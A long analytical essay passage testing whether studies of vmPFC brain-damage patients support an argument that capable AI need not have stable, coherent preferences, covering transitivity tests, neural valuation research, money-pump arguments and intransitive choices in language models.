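The model cannot show that the patients have rankings, though, because it assumes a ranking and estimates the noise around it. It also cannot establish what the noise is. Threshold, drift and noise can be estimated only relative to one another, so the researchers had to fix one, and they chose the threshold. Higher noise with a fixed threshold is equivalent to ordinary noise with a lower threshold and a slower drift, which would mean that patients decide on less evidence and that the evidence they get is weaker.

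Even if the patients' preferences do vary more, this need not mean they have trouble working out what things are worth. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may instead help people settle on the same ranking each time, for example by recalling what they chose before.

Greater variability might also explain why some studies disagree. Messimeris and colleagues point out that some studies find vmPFC patients less willing than other people to wait for a larger reward, while others find no difference. If a patient's answers vary a lot, small studies of the same deficit could easily get different results.

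### What passing the test can show

Yu and colleagues conclude that people need the vmPFC for "strong and reliable preferences, but not for being a rational decision maker". They describe their evidence for transitive preferences as unambiguous. The first half of the conclusion is well supported, but the second is stronger than their test can support.

Someone who chose by flipping a coin would pass the test, so passing does not by itself show that a person has preferences. At least one patient may have passed this way. That patient's ten percentages for choices between artworks were all between 53% and 73%, and a chi-squared test does not distinguish them from coin tosses (p ≈ 0.23). The artworks were chosen to be similar in appeal, so the patient may have had no strong feelings about them, but it would still be odd to call those choices evidence of rationality. Most of the published percentages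 are much further from 50%, which is better evidence of preferences than passing the test.

Noise can also hide a real cycle. Suppose a patient prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and follows each of these preferences with probability p. The triangle sum is p + p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only if p is more than two thirds. A circular preference that the patient follows 65% of the time would therefore pass the test, however many times the experimenter repeats the pairs. This is a weakness in a test for these patients, because their choices are known to be noisy.

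Steady choosers have the opposite problem, because the mixture model treats every answer as a true preference of the moment. It doesn't allow for slips, so someone who is nearly always consistent can fail by slipping twice. The patient who came closest to a significant violation, with a p-value of 0.05 for gambles, chose the top-ranked gamble over the second 15 times out of 15, the second over the third 14 times, and the top one over the third 13 times. The sum is 1.07, but hardly anyone would call that a circular preference. Such slips may partly explain why healthy people failed more often than patients. The totals don't show that brain damage makes people more transitive, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

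Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, raises a more basic objection. Suppose a woman goes through all three pairs 100 times. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Her choices are circular in every round, yet her overall proportions are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, almost the same as the lecturer's, and she passes. Telling the two women apart requires knowing which answers occurred together in the same round, and the percentages for each pair do not include that information.

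Birnbaum also doubts the statistical test's assumption that repeated choices are independent. In the data from the 18 students, he found that 15 gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, so their tastes seem to have drifted during the experiment. Yu and colleagues took similar precautions to keep repeated choices independent, but they do not report checking whether their participants' answers drifted.

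He prefers a model in which people have fixed preferences within a block of trials and sometimes slip. Experimenters can estimate the rate of slips by offering the same pair twice in a block. If someone slips with probability e each time, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who reverses 18% of the time has a slip rate of 10%. The model treats any order or circle that remains after allowing for slips as the person's true preference. Under this model, the vmPFC patients' preferences could be as stable as anyone's, but the patients could fail to act on them more often. Yu and colleagues do not test this possibility. A patient who takes one chocolate bar over another 12 times out of 15 may prefer the other one a fifth of the time, or may always prefer the first and slip a fifth of the time.

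Even so, Birnbaum does not claim that circular preferences are widespread. He agrees with Regenwetter and his co-authors that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming". In one study of 327 people choosing between gambles, he and a colleague estimated that only 1% were truly intransitive on a set of three gambles.

### Sample size and repetitions

The small number of patients also limits the result. If one in five people with vmPFC damage would fail the test, a sample of 13 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. So the finding is compatible with a minority of patients having circular preferences.

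The number of repetitions limits what the test can detect in each person. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated its power by simulating 1,000 choosers who violated the mixture model in random ways. With 20 repetitions per pair, the test detected 76.6% of them. Yu and colleagues used only 15 repetitions to avoid tiring older people with brain injuries, and they acknowledge that this is below the usual rule of thumb.

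How much that matters depends on the strength of the cycle. With 15 repetitions and three items tested on their own, the test would almost always catch a cycle that a patient follows 90% of the time, but it would catch only about a third of cycles followed 75% of the time. The absence of any violation in 39 tests is therefore good evidence that strong, fixed cycles are not typical after vmPFC damage, but much weaker evidence about weak cycles.

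A nonsignificant result is also not evidence for transitivity. Tversky had selected eight people who seemed prone to circular choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues' test found that only one of them clearly violated the mixture model. But Ranyard and colleagues report that a later analysis of the same data found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for three of the eight. That analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how well two rival models predict the data and can therefore favor either one. Across Tversky's study and four replications, such analyses found strong evidence against the inequalities for about a quarter of participants.

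Those participants were choosing between gambles, and five of the six violations in the experiment by Yu and colleagues also involved gambles. Six violations in 129 tests would be unremarkable at a 5% cutoff, but four of them have p-values that round to 0.00, and chance alone should produce fewer than one that small. Some people with an intact vmPFC probably violate the mixture model when they choose between gambles, perhaps because they compare prizes and chances separately, like the man who ignored small differences in the odds. If so, an undamaged valuation system doesn't guarantee transitive choices either.

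Yu and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could run a Bayesian comparison on the patients' data without testing anyone again. It might also be possible to follow Birnbaum's advice and look for circular choices within single rounds, since each block contained enough choices for three rounds of all ten pairs.

### What becomes of step 3

Step 3 of the argument about AI claims that the patients' choices become incoherent, but the error counts already showed only a difference of degree. The claim could still have been true in a stronger sense if the patients' preferences were circular, but the best available experiment tested for this and did not find it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that vmPFC damage makes choices less stable.

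Step 4 must also be weakened, from the claim that coherence depends on the damaged system to the claim that some of the stability of preferences does. Yu and colleagues suspect that other brain regions compensate for the loss, which would explain why the patients still have rankings. Step 5 then becomes the claim that a capable AI need not have stable preferences.

Saying that the patients' preferences are unstable is a weaker claim than saying they are intransitive, but it still matters. An agent that ranks three outcomes ABC on Monday and CBA on Tuesday is transitive on both days, yet nobody could predict what it will do on Wednesday by working out its goals. Forecasts that a powerful AI will pursue the same ends in every situation depend on its ranking being stable, and the triangle inequality does not test for that. The patients are relevant to those forecasts because their rankings are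 less stable than other people's, though the difference is small.

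## Whether the damaged region is the only valuation system

People with vmPFC damage can still rank chocolate bars and artworks, though less steadily than other people, so something other than the vmPFC must be supplying much of the ranking. That is awkward for the argument about AI, which assumes that the injury removes a dedicated valuation system. "Dedicated" could mean any of these things:

- The brain computes subjective value in one place, and no other place can take over.
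- The brain computes value as a quantity distinct from its beliefs about the world, whether in one place or in many.
- Some part of the brain computes value and does nothing else.

A brain can compute value without a region dedicated to it, because several regions may each compute their own values. A region that does compute value may also do other things. The argument about AI depends only on whether an agent computes value, because where it does so makes no difference to its preferences. But lesion studies mostly test whether value is computed in a particular region. If many regions compute value together, damage to one of them may do little harm, and the same would be true if the brain had no distinct value signal at all.

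### What an injury can show

Damasio's patient EVR still reasoned well after his brain damage but made bad choices. His case is a single dissociation, in which an injury impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation doesn't show that the two abilities depend on separate systems, because the impaired ability may demand more of the same system. A sprained ankle, for example, can stop someone from running but not from walking, and this doesn't show that people have a separate organ for running.

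A double dissociation would be stronger evidence, but it would require a second group of patients, with damage elsewhere, who reason badly but choose consistently. The studies of simple choices include no such group. The frontal controls in the 2012 study chose fairly consistently, but they reasoned no worse than the vmPFC patients.

Messimeris and colleagues describe something closer to a double dissociation, but between two kinds of valuation. The vmPFC seems critical for learning the value of stimuli, such as which of two pictures leads to a reward, but not for learning the value of actions, such as which way to move a lever. Learning the value of actions depends instead on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies higher on the brain's inner surface. If that is right, the brain learns values in at least two regions.

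A dissociation cannot show that a region has only one function, because researchers can test only a limited number of abilities. Valuation also looks unlikely to be the vmPFC's only function. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that implicates the region in remembering past events and in forming schemas, which are general frameworks for familiar situations.

### Neurons that track value

The best evidence for a dedicated place for valuation comes from monkeys. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques choosing between juices in varying amounts. This region is the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes, and its medial part belongs to the vmPFC. In an example from Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey that is equally likely to choose one unit of grape juice or three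 units of apple juice values grape three times as highly. Some neurons fired at about the same rate when the monkey chose two units of grape as when it chose six units of apple, so they were tracking value and not the type of juice.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, then added a third juice and offered the three in pairs. A neuron's response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was on offer. They call this menu invariance, and it is directly connected to transitivity, because values that don't depend on the alternative can't produce a stable cycle of choices. If a monkey consistently chose grape over apple, apple over water, and water over grape, values could explain its choices only if the value of at least one drink depended on the alternative. For example, grape might be worth a lot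 beside apple and very little beside water.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad suggest that transitivity "may be rooted in the activity of individual neurons". The reasoning is sound, but menu invariance rules out only one source of cycles. A neuron's response to grape juice could drift over a morning without depending on the alternative, and choices made at different times could then form a cycle. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of instability in patients. Padoa-Schioppa told the Harvard Gazette that the neurons could help explain why decisions are consistent "over the short term".

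Over longer periods, the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so a given firing rate can stand for a small value in one setting and a large one in another. The full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, according to *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011).

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also review lesion experiments in monkeys, many of which used a devaluation test. The experimenter lets a monkey eat its fill of one food, then offers a choice between objects that lead to that food and objects that lead to another. Healthy monkeys switch to the other food, but monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex switch much less. Damage to the amygdala also disrupts these choices, while damage to the hippocampus or several other frontal areas does not. Damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex spares working memory,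 rule-following and several other abilities. They conclude that computing value is the region's "primary function".

This is weaker evidence about the patients than it first appears, for two reasons. First, damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the part usually counted as vmPFC, did not impair the monkeys on this test. Patients' injuries often include the central part as well, so human studies can rarely separate the effects of damage to the two regions. Second, the monkeys with central damage kept their basic food preferences, so they had not lost their values, although they may have had trouble updating them when full.

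Padoa-Schioppa and Cai go further and take the budget experiment with juice and chocolate to show that orbitofrontal lesions "disrupt the very ability to compute and/or to compare any subjective value". They wrote this eleven years before Yu and colleagues published their test with repeated choices, and their claim is hard to reconcile with a patient who chose a favorite artwork over the others 58 times out of 60.

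### Value signals in other regions

Recordings from neurons are also evidence against a single valuation region. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites 2020 experiments in which electrical stimulation causally linked orbitofrontal value signals to monkeys' choices, but it also lists studies that found value signals in many other regions. *Neuronal representations of value* explains that neurons in the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, respond to the value of a place or an action, whereas orbitofrontal neurons respond to the value of the good itself.

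Even menu invariance is not unique to the orbitofrontal cortex. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports it in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. The first response there to a newly viewed option depended on the menu, but by the last 300 milliseconds before the reward, activity for options of a given value rank was stable across menus.

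The ventral striatum is the most likely candidate to compensate for vmPFC damage, since its activity also tracks value across many kinds of goods. It seems to matter more than the vmPFC for some behavior. People normally move their eyes faster for a larger reward. Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC damage moderately weakens this effect, while damage to the ventral striatum and the neighboring pallidum abolishes it.

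Researchers can now also alter the striatum's activity in healthy people. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, 26 adults received focused ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and in other sessions received ultrasound to a different region or a sham treatment. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens changed how quickly people learned from rewards and how often they repeated a rewarded choice. This is causal evidence that the striatum contributes to value-based learning, but not that it keeps preferences consistent. Yu and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether striatal damage makes choices more variable.

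### Damage to the hippocampus

The evidence for the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its role in memory, is more direct. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) asked three groups to choose between pairs of candy bars: 31 epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage, 30 patients whose epilepsy began outside the temporal lobe, and 30 healthy people.

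| Group | Average share of candy-bar choices that were intransitive | Median | Average for a control task (picking the larger number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage | 6.07% | 4.56% | 0.50% |
| Other epilepsy | 3.37% | 2.72% | 1.00% |
| Healthy | 2.75% | 2.94% | 0.14% |

Someone choosing at random would score 25% on this measure. The hippocampal patients scored well below that, but their average was about twice that of healthy people. The medians differ less, so a few very inconsistent patients probably account for part of the difference in averages. Among the 16 patients with usable brain scans, those with more damage made more intransitive choices.

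The control task is weak, as Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge. Hardly anyone makes mistakes about which of two numbers is larger, so the patients might still have trouble with difficult choices of any kind. Counting cycles also cannot distinguish unstable preferences from circular ones. Enkavi and colleagues interpret the cycles as noise in the values. Yu and colleagues, using a better method, reached the same interpretation for vmPFC patients.

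Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) used a harder control task in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*. They tested six people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue, and 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal IQ. Everyone first valued individual foods in an auction, then chose between pairs of them. In the control task, they judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow, a judgment that experimenters can make as hard as they like.

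The amnesic patients did about as well and as fast as healthy people on the dots. With foods, they took almost twice as long and their choices agreed less well with their own earlier valuations. They still tended to choose the food they had valued more highly, so they were not guessing. Bakkour and colleagues propose that people compare familiar foods partly by recalling or imagining what it is like to eat them, and that the patients kept trying to do this without much success.

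These six patients had verbal IQs between 88 and 131. Preserved reasoning and erratic choices are not enough to identify a dedicated valuation system, because by that test the hippocampus would be one, and it plainly does much besides valuing things. It seems more likely that valuation draws on several general abilities, including memory, and that damage to any of them can make choices noisier.

The deficits differ, though. Damage to the hippocampus makes choices slower and less consistent, whereas damage to the vmPFC makes them less consistent without slowing them, at least in the laboratory. Both groups also fail the Iowa gambling task, but a total score would not show how their choices differ. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that vmPFC patients tend to prefer the risky decks, while hippocampal patients develop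 no preference for any deck.

Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes may matter too, since the frontal controls in Yu and colleagues' experiment also made many errors. But no single frontal control stood out from the healthy group, and Yu and colleagues seem right to be reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the result.

### What vmPFC damage leaves intact

The largest recent lesion experiment on value-based choice also found much of valuation intact. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. On half of the trials, the credits went to an anonymous stranger.

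When working for themselves, the vmPFC patients earned about as much as the other groups, and larger rewards increased their willingness to work by a normal amount. When working for the stranger, they earned about a quarter less than either group. They were also less sensitive to effort, accepting 81% of the easiest offers, compared with 92% for healthy people, but about the same share of the hardest ones. So they could still weigh reward against effort, but they weighted some factors differently from healthy people.

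Lockwood and colleagues also found that damage to one medial part of the vmPFC was associated with less willingness to help the stranger, while damage to a more lateral part was associated with more. Studies that treat the vmPFC as a single unit may therefore be averaging opposite effects.

*Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews other experiments in which the injury changed what people's values depended on. When choosing between political candidates, vmPFC patients gave less weight than other people to how competent the candidates looked, but about the usual weight to how attractive they were. When judging art, they gave less weight to emotion but not to visual balance. The patients did well when they could add up the value of each feature of an object, but had trouble when its value depended on a combination of features. For example, someone who likes pickles and ice cream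 separately may not like them together.

This suggests that the vmPFC contributes to some values more than others, which would help explain why its loss has such uneven effects. None of it is incoherence, because a voter who ignores competence can still rank every candidate consistently.

In their review, Messimeris and colleagues similarly argue that the vmPFC may have "a modulatory rather than a necessary role at the time of decision", because the effects of damage on choice are mostly moderate and differ from study to study. They find more consistent evidence that people need the region to update values, as when a reward moves to another option or a food loses its appeal after a large meal. This leaves little support for the claim that the vmPFC is the only place where the brain computes value. There is much stronger support for the claim that the brain has a distinct value signal somewhere,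 but it comes mainly from recordings and stimulation, not from patients with vmPFC damage.

### Less biased bets after damage

In some tasks, vmPFC damage seems to make decisions more rational. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) tested 16 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on one side, 33 healthy people, and MJ, a man with rare damage to the vmPFC on both sides.

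In each of 160 trials, participants chose red or blue and then bet £1, £2, £5, £10 or £20 on the result. Each color had either a 70% or a 30% chance of winning, independently of the other, and these chances changed every 8 or 16 trials without warning. A £20 bet on a 70% color gains £8 on average, while a £1 bet on a 30% color loses 40 pence, so the best strategy is to bet high on a good color and low on a bad one.

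Healthy people departed from this strategy in two ways. They kept their bets too close to their bet on the previous trial. They also bet less when the color they had rejected also had a good chance of winning, as if doubt about which color was better made a loss more likely. If both colors have a 70% chance of winning, that doubt is irrelevant to how much to bet.

The patients with damage on one side showed less of the first bias and practically none of the second. MJ showed less of the first but a normal amount of the second, and his bets followed the chances of winning more closely than healthy people's did. He won £114, more than anyone else, while healthy people averaged £13.97. He did not pick the winning color significantly more often, so his advantage came from how he bet.

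This is a striking result, but MJ is one man, and luck has a large effect on total winnings when a single bet can reach £20. The pattern of his bets is better evidence than the total. The other patients did not profit from being less biased. They won £8.24 on average, slightly less than healthy people, though they also bet more and completed fewer trials. MJ had been injured in an assault 29 years earlier, so his brain had plenty of time to adapt, and Manohar and colleagues warn that a blow to the head can cause damage that scans miss. Outside the laboratory, MJ can take more than half an hour to choose from a menu.

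Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, found a similar benefit from vmPFC damage in a different task. Participants filled a net with one kind of seafood over many trials and lost everything in it if they switched to another kind. Healthy people stuck with their first choice too long, even when switching would have filled the net sooner. Among 26 people with brain lesions, those with vmPFC damage were less prone to this and did better as a result.

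### Repeating a ranking without computing value

In both tasks, people did worse because they let earlier decisions influence later ones too much. The same habit would make someone look more consistent when she chooses between the same two chocolate bars for the fifteenth time. If the vmPFC carries earlier decisions forward, losing it could improve betting and make preferences less stable.

This would fit Yu and colleagues' suggestion that the region may help people repeat a ranking without computing the values behind it. They suggest that the repetition might come from memory of earlier choices, or from a familiar setting bringing the same tastes to mind each time. Vaidya and Fellows make a related proposal that the vmPFC and hippocampus together stabilize choices by ordering options by their remembered outcomes.

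There is some evidence that the vmPFC only repeats rankings formed elsewhere in the brain. Manohar and colleagues cite work in which vmPFC damage made choices unstable but left people able to value single objects, and Vaidya and Fellows report that patients' valuations of complex items, taken one at a time, were reliable. But damage to a region that only repeated rankings should not change what people value, and the patients gave less weight to competence and emotion. The vmPFC may well both repeat rankings and help determine what people value.

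The hippocampal patients' inconsistency does not seem to come from forgetting their earlier answers. If healthy people avoided cycles by remembering their answers, they should make fewer cycles as the session goes on, but Enkavi and colleagues found no such decline. Cycles were more common when the three choices were further apart in the session, but this was equally true of healthy people and patients. Running the same analysis on vmPFC patients would be useful.

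The difference matters for step 4 of the argument about AI, the claim that reasoning cannot replace what the patients have lost. Reasoning may be a poor substitute for feeling that mangoes are better than peaches. But if the patients have mainly lost the ability to stick to earlier rankings, a written list might replace that ability, and so might an AI's memory of its previous choices.

### The limits of injuries in adulthood

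Messimeris and colleagues point out that damage to both sides of the vmPFC is rare, so the intact side may be compensating in most patients, and that studies typically include about ten patients or fewer. A slow-growing tumor, unlike a stroke, also gives the brain time to reorganize before surgery. Small effects could therefore mean either that the vmPFC matters little for consistent choice or that few patients have lost enough of it to show a larger effect. Ablation in an artificial neural network avoids this problem because researchers know exactly which part they have removed.

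Stimulation could in principle help, since researchers can compare the same person with and without it. Kroker, Rehbein and colleagues (2026) report in *Non‐Invasive Brain Stimulation of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Improves Behavioral Inhibition* that stimulating the vmPFC made people better at holding back in a gambling task. But Messimeris and colleagues caution that the usual electrical and magnetic methods mostly affect the brain's outer surface and can hardly reach regions as deep as the vmPFC.

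Age at injury may matter even more. A woman who has a stroke at 55 has eaten chocolate for decades, and she may remember which bars she likes even if she could no longer work it out without those memories. Her consistent choices would then show that she can use old preferences without an intact vmPFC, but not that she could have formed them without one. This possibility fits the findings that adult patients have the most consistent difficulty when values change and that injuries early in life tend to cause more severe problems than later ones.

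An AI in training has no such store of old preferences of its own, although it may absorb other people's from text. Adults with brain damage are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could develop stable preferences without a valuation system. A closer test would introduce patients to unfamiliar foods after their injury, then repeatedly ask them to choose between the same pairs.

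## Money pumps and the pressure to be coherent

An agent without a dedicated valuation system might still develop stable preferences if unstable ones led to large enough losses. The best-known argument that capable AI will be coherent relies on this idea. According to this argument, incoherent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation, and capable agents will avoid exploitation, so they will act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Patients with vmPFC damage seem to be a problem for the second step. They can reason and have an interest in choosing well, but their choices stay variable.

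### The argument from exploitation

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean who is hiring a professor. The professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The dean keeps offering the contract the professor prefers to the current one, for a $20 bribe. After three bribes the professor is back with the first contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

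*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends this reasoning beyond circular preferences. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Her mistake was to buy oranges at 4 apples each and sell them at 2 or 3. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because making no trades would have left her with more apples and just as many oranges.

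Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he adds that a powerful AI's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to notice, so that it would look coherent to them.

The mathematics comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent acts as if maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
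- **Transitivity:** the same condition as before, extended to cover indifference as well as preference.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers a lottery ticket for A to an otherwise identical ticket for B.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when that chance is low enough.

The theorem does not cover exploitation. To derive a prediction about AI from it, someone has to show that violating any of its conditions exposes an agent to losses, and that a capable AI will avoid those losses.

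### The dispute over completeness

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem shows this. The theorems people cite either aren't about exploitation, apply only to an agent's beliefs, or assume some of the conditions they are supposed to establish. He thinks completeness is the condition people most often take for granted.

Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the Lisbon job would make her prefer it. But even with the extra money, she can't rank the two. She has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

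A recruiter might try to exploit her. She holds the Lisbon offer with the extra $100, and he proposes swapping it for Oslo. She may agree, because she doesn't prefer Lisbon. He then proposes swapping Oslo for Lisbon without the $100, and she may agree again. She would then have the same job she started with, for $100 a year less. But her preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse Lisbon without the $100, because she has already given up Lisbon with it, and keep Oslo. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the poorer Lisbon offer to Oslo.

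Yudkowsky replied with the Complete Class Theorem. Roughly, a plan maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other plan does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, and Yudkowsky offered money pumps as the argument for both assumptions. A trader can charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each swap around the circle. If an agent can't compare two goods, it should have no objection to swapping them, so the trader can use those swaps to complete a circle.

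Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only circular preferences, which is less than transitivity requires. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C violates transitivity without having circular preferences. He also argued that the second pump fails against an agent that follows his policy. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's cases to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between everything. He offered instead the example of an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but has a gap between B and each version of A.

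Thornley's logic is stronger than his critic's, but his defense of such agents assumes that they have considerable foresight. In the same discussion, the critic described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a preferential gap between A and C (it prefers neither). The agent picks C over A, pays a penny to trade C for B, and pays another to trade B for A, which it could have had for free. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about these trades in advance would pick A at the start. He then admitted that he had become less sure advanced AI would have this knowledge, and that without it the money pump seems to work.

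Gaps also complicate the evidence from patients. In the experiments on repeated choices, participants had to pick one of two items each time. Someone with a gap between two chocolate bars might pick one eight times and the other seven, just like someone whose ranking keeps changing. Adding a small bonus to one bar would help show whether the person was indifferent, but no study has done this with patients.

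### Bales's assessment

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them.

Nobody has found an exploitation argument for continuity, which undermines the first claim, that such arguments support all four conditions. Suppose an AI will not accept any risk of a terrible outcome, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The AI gets a little safety for its penny, so this is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish. Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the argument for completeness, and suspects that it succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

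The second premise is that AI will not be exploitable. Bales notes that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular choices. Humans violate the conditions for coherence, while many other animals nearly meet them, so intelligence may not bring coherence. He does not consider these comparisons decisive and gives more weight to benefits and drawbacks.

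Immunity to money pumps is useful only if somebody knows about the agent's incoherent preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means. Even then, the exploiter could use false information, threats or better knowledge of the stock market instead, so coherence alone would not have protected EVR from his business partner.

Making an AI immune to money pumps also takes effort that developers could use to make it better at something else, and exact expected utility calculations are intractable when the agent describes the world in much detail. An AI designing its own successor has another reason to hesitate before making it coherent. If the original AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a coherent successor must drop one of these preferences. If it drops the preference for C over A, it might pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

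Contrary to the third premise, knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility would not be informative by itself, because some utility function fits any behavior. For example, an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back may like having a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. A forecast of the AI's behavior therefore also needs assumptions about what the AI values.

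Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI towards resembling an agent that nobody can exploit, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. He does not measure the benefits or drawbacks, so it is still unclear how strong this push will be.

### What unstable preferences cost

The size of the push depends partly on how much an unstable agent loses. The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result.

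An agent holds one of two items, A or B. A trader repeatedly offers to swap the agent's item for the other one, charging one cent per swap. The agent has no memory. At each offer it favours A with probability p, regardless of what it favoured before, and it pays to swap if it favours the item it doesn't hold.

After each offer, the agent holds whichever item it has just favoured, so it holds A with probability p. There are two ways it can swap at the next offer:

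- It holds A but now favours B, with probability p(1−p).
- It holds B but now favours A, with probability (1−p)p.

Its long-run rate of swapping is therefore 2p(1−p).

| Agent | Average cost of 100 offers |
|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, already holding the best item | 0 cents |
| Favours A 90% of the time | 18 cents |
| Favours A 80% of the time | 32 cents |
| Favours A 50% of the time | 50 cents |
| Equal shares of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB | 67 cents |
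| Fixed cycle over three items | 100 cents |

In the last two rows, the trader always offers the next item around the circle. The agent with three rankings in equal shares passes the transitivity test, exactly at the limit, but still loses two thirds as much as an agent with a fixed cycle. The agents with only two items can't fail the test, because a cycle needs three items. A trader can therefore exploit preferences that no transitivity test would reject.

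Whether this is exploitation depends on when the agent uses the item. Someone who pays to switch from a history podcast to music and listens at once has bought something she wanted. But suppose the item is a chocolate bar that she will eat only after the last offer, and she favours bar A 90% of the time. If she keeps A throughout, she has a 90% chance of ending up with the bar she wants. If she swaps whenever her preference changes, she will have paid 18 cents to lower that chance to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

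The same formula gives a rough estimate of what a patient might lose, because the agent swaps exactly when two successive answers to the same question differ. Yu and colleagues published full choice percentages for the four patients who made the most errors. Applying the formula to these percentages and averaging over all 30 pairs gives losses of about 24, 26, 33 and 43 cents per 100 offers. These figures assume the patients would pay a cent for a slight preference and that successive answers are independent. If a patient's tastes drift slowly, successive answers will agree more often and the trader will make less. The researchers also chose items of similar appeal, which makes anyone's choices less consistent, so healthy people would lose money too.

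An agent loses money this way because it changes its ranking between trades. If it picked a ranking at random before the first offer in a series of trades and kept it throughout, it would stop paying once it had its favourite item, though its choices might differ completely from one day to the next.

### Language models and circular preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it uses these probabilities to select one. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system built this way must have intransitive preferences. Suppose a model's answers about three actions reflect the following probabilities.

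| Ranking, from best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When the model must choose between A and B, it gives A a probability of 0.6, because the rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6. For the same reason, it gives 0.6 to B over C and 0.6 to C over A. If the software always selects the most likely answer, the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A trader who offered swaps around this cycle for a cent each would make $1 from 100 offers.

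The software may instead select answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. The same model would then lose about 60 cents and pass the triangle inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is only 0.8. So the same probabilities can produce either a fixed cycle or unstable preferences that pass a transitivity test, depending on how the software selects answers.

Goldstein describes the problem as architectural, but his argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's probabilities for different questions are consistent with one another, given what the questions mean. The second is that the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. If one ranking has more than half the probability, always choosing the most likely answer will follow that ranking and produce no cycle. Goldstein expects models to remain uncertain because they learn to predict varied human writing and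 their training penalizes extreme predictions. That is plausible for a model of text in general, but it does not show that a particular model is uncertain about a particular choice.

Recent evidence gives him some support. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that, in every model and dataset tested, the inconsistencies were too large for a single ranking plus random noise to explain. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the choices models state in a single token (a word or part of one) are coherent about economic content, although economically irrelevant features can also affect these choices.

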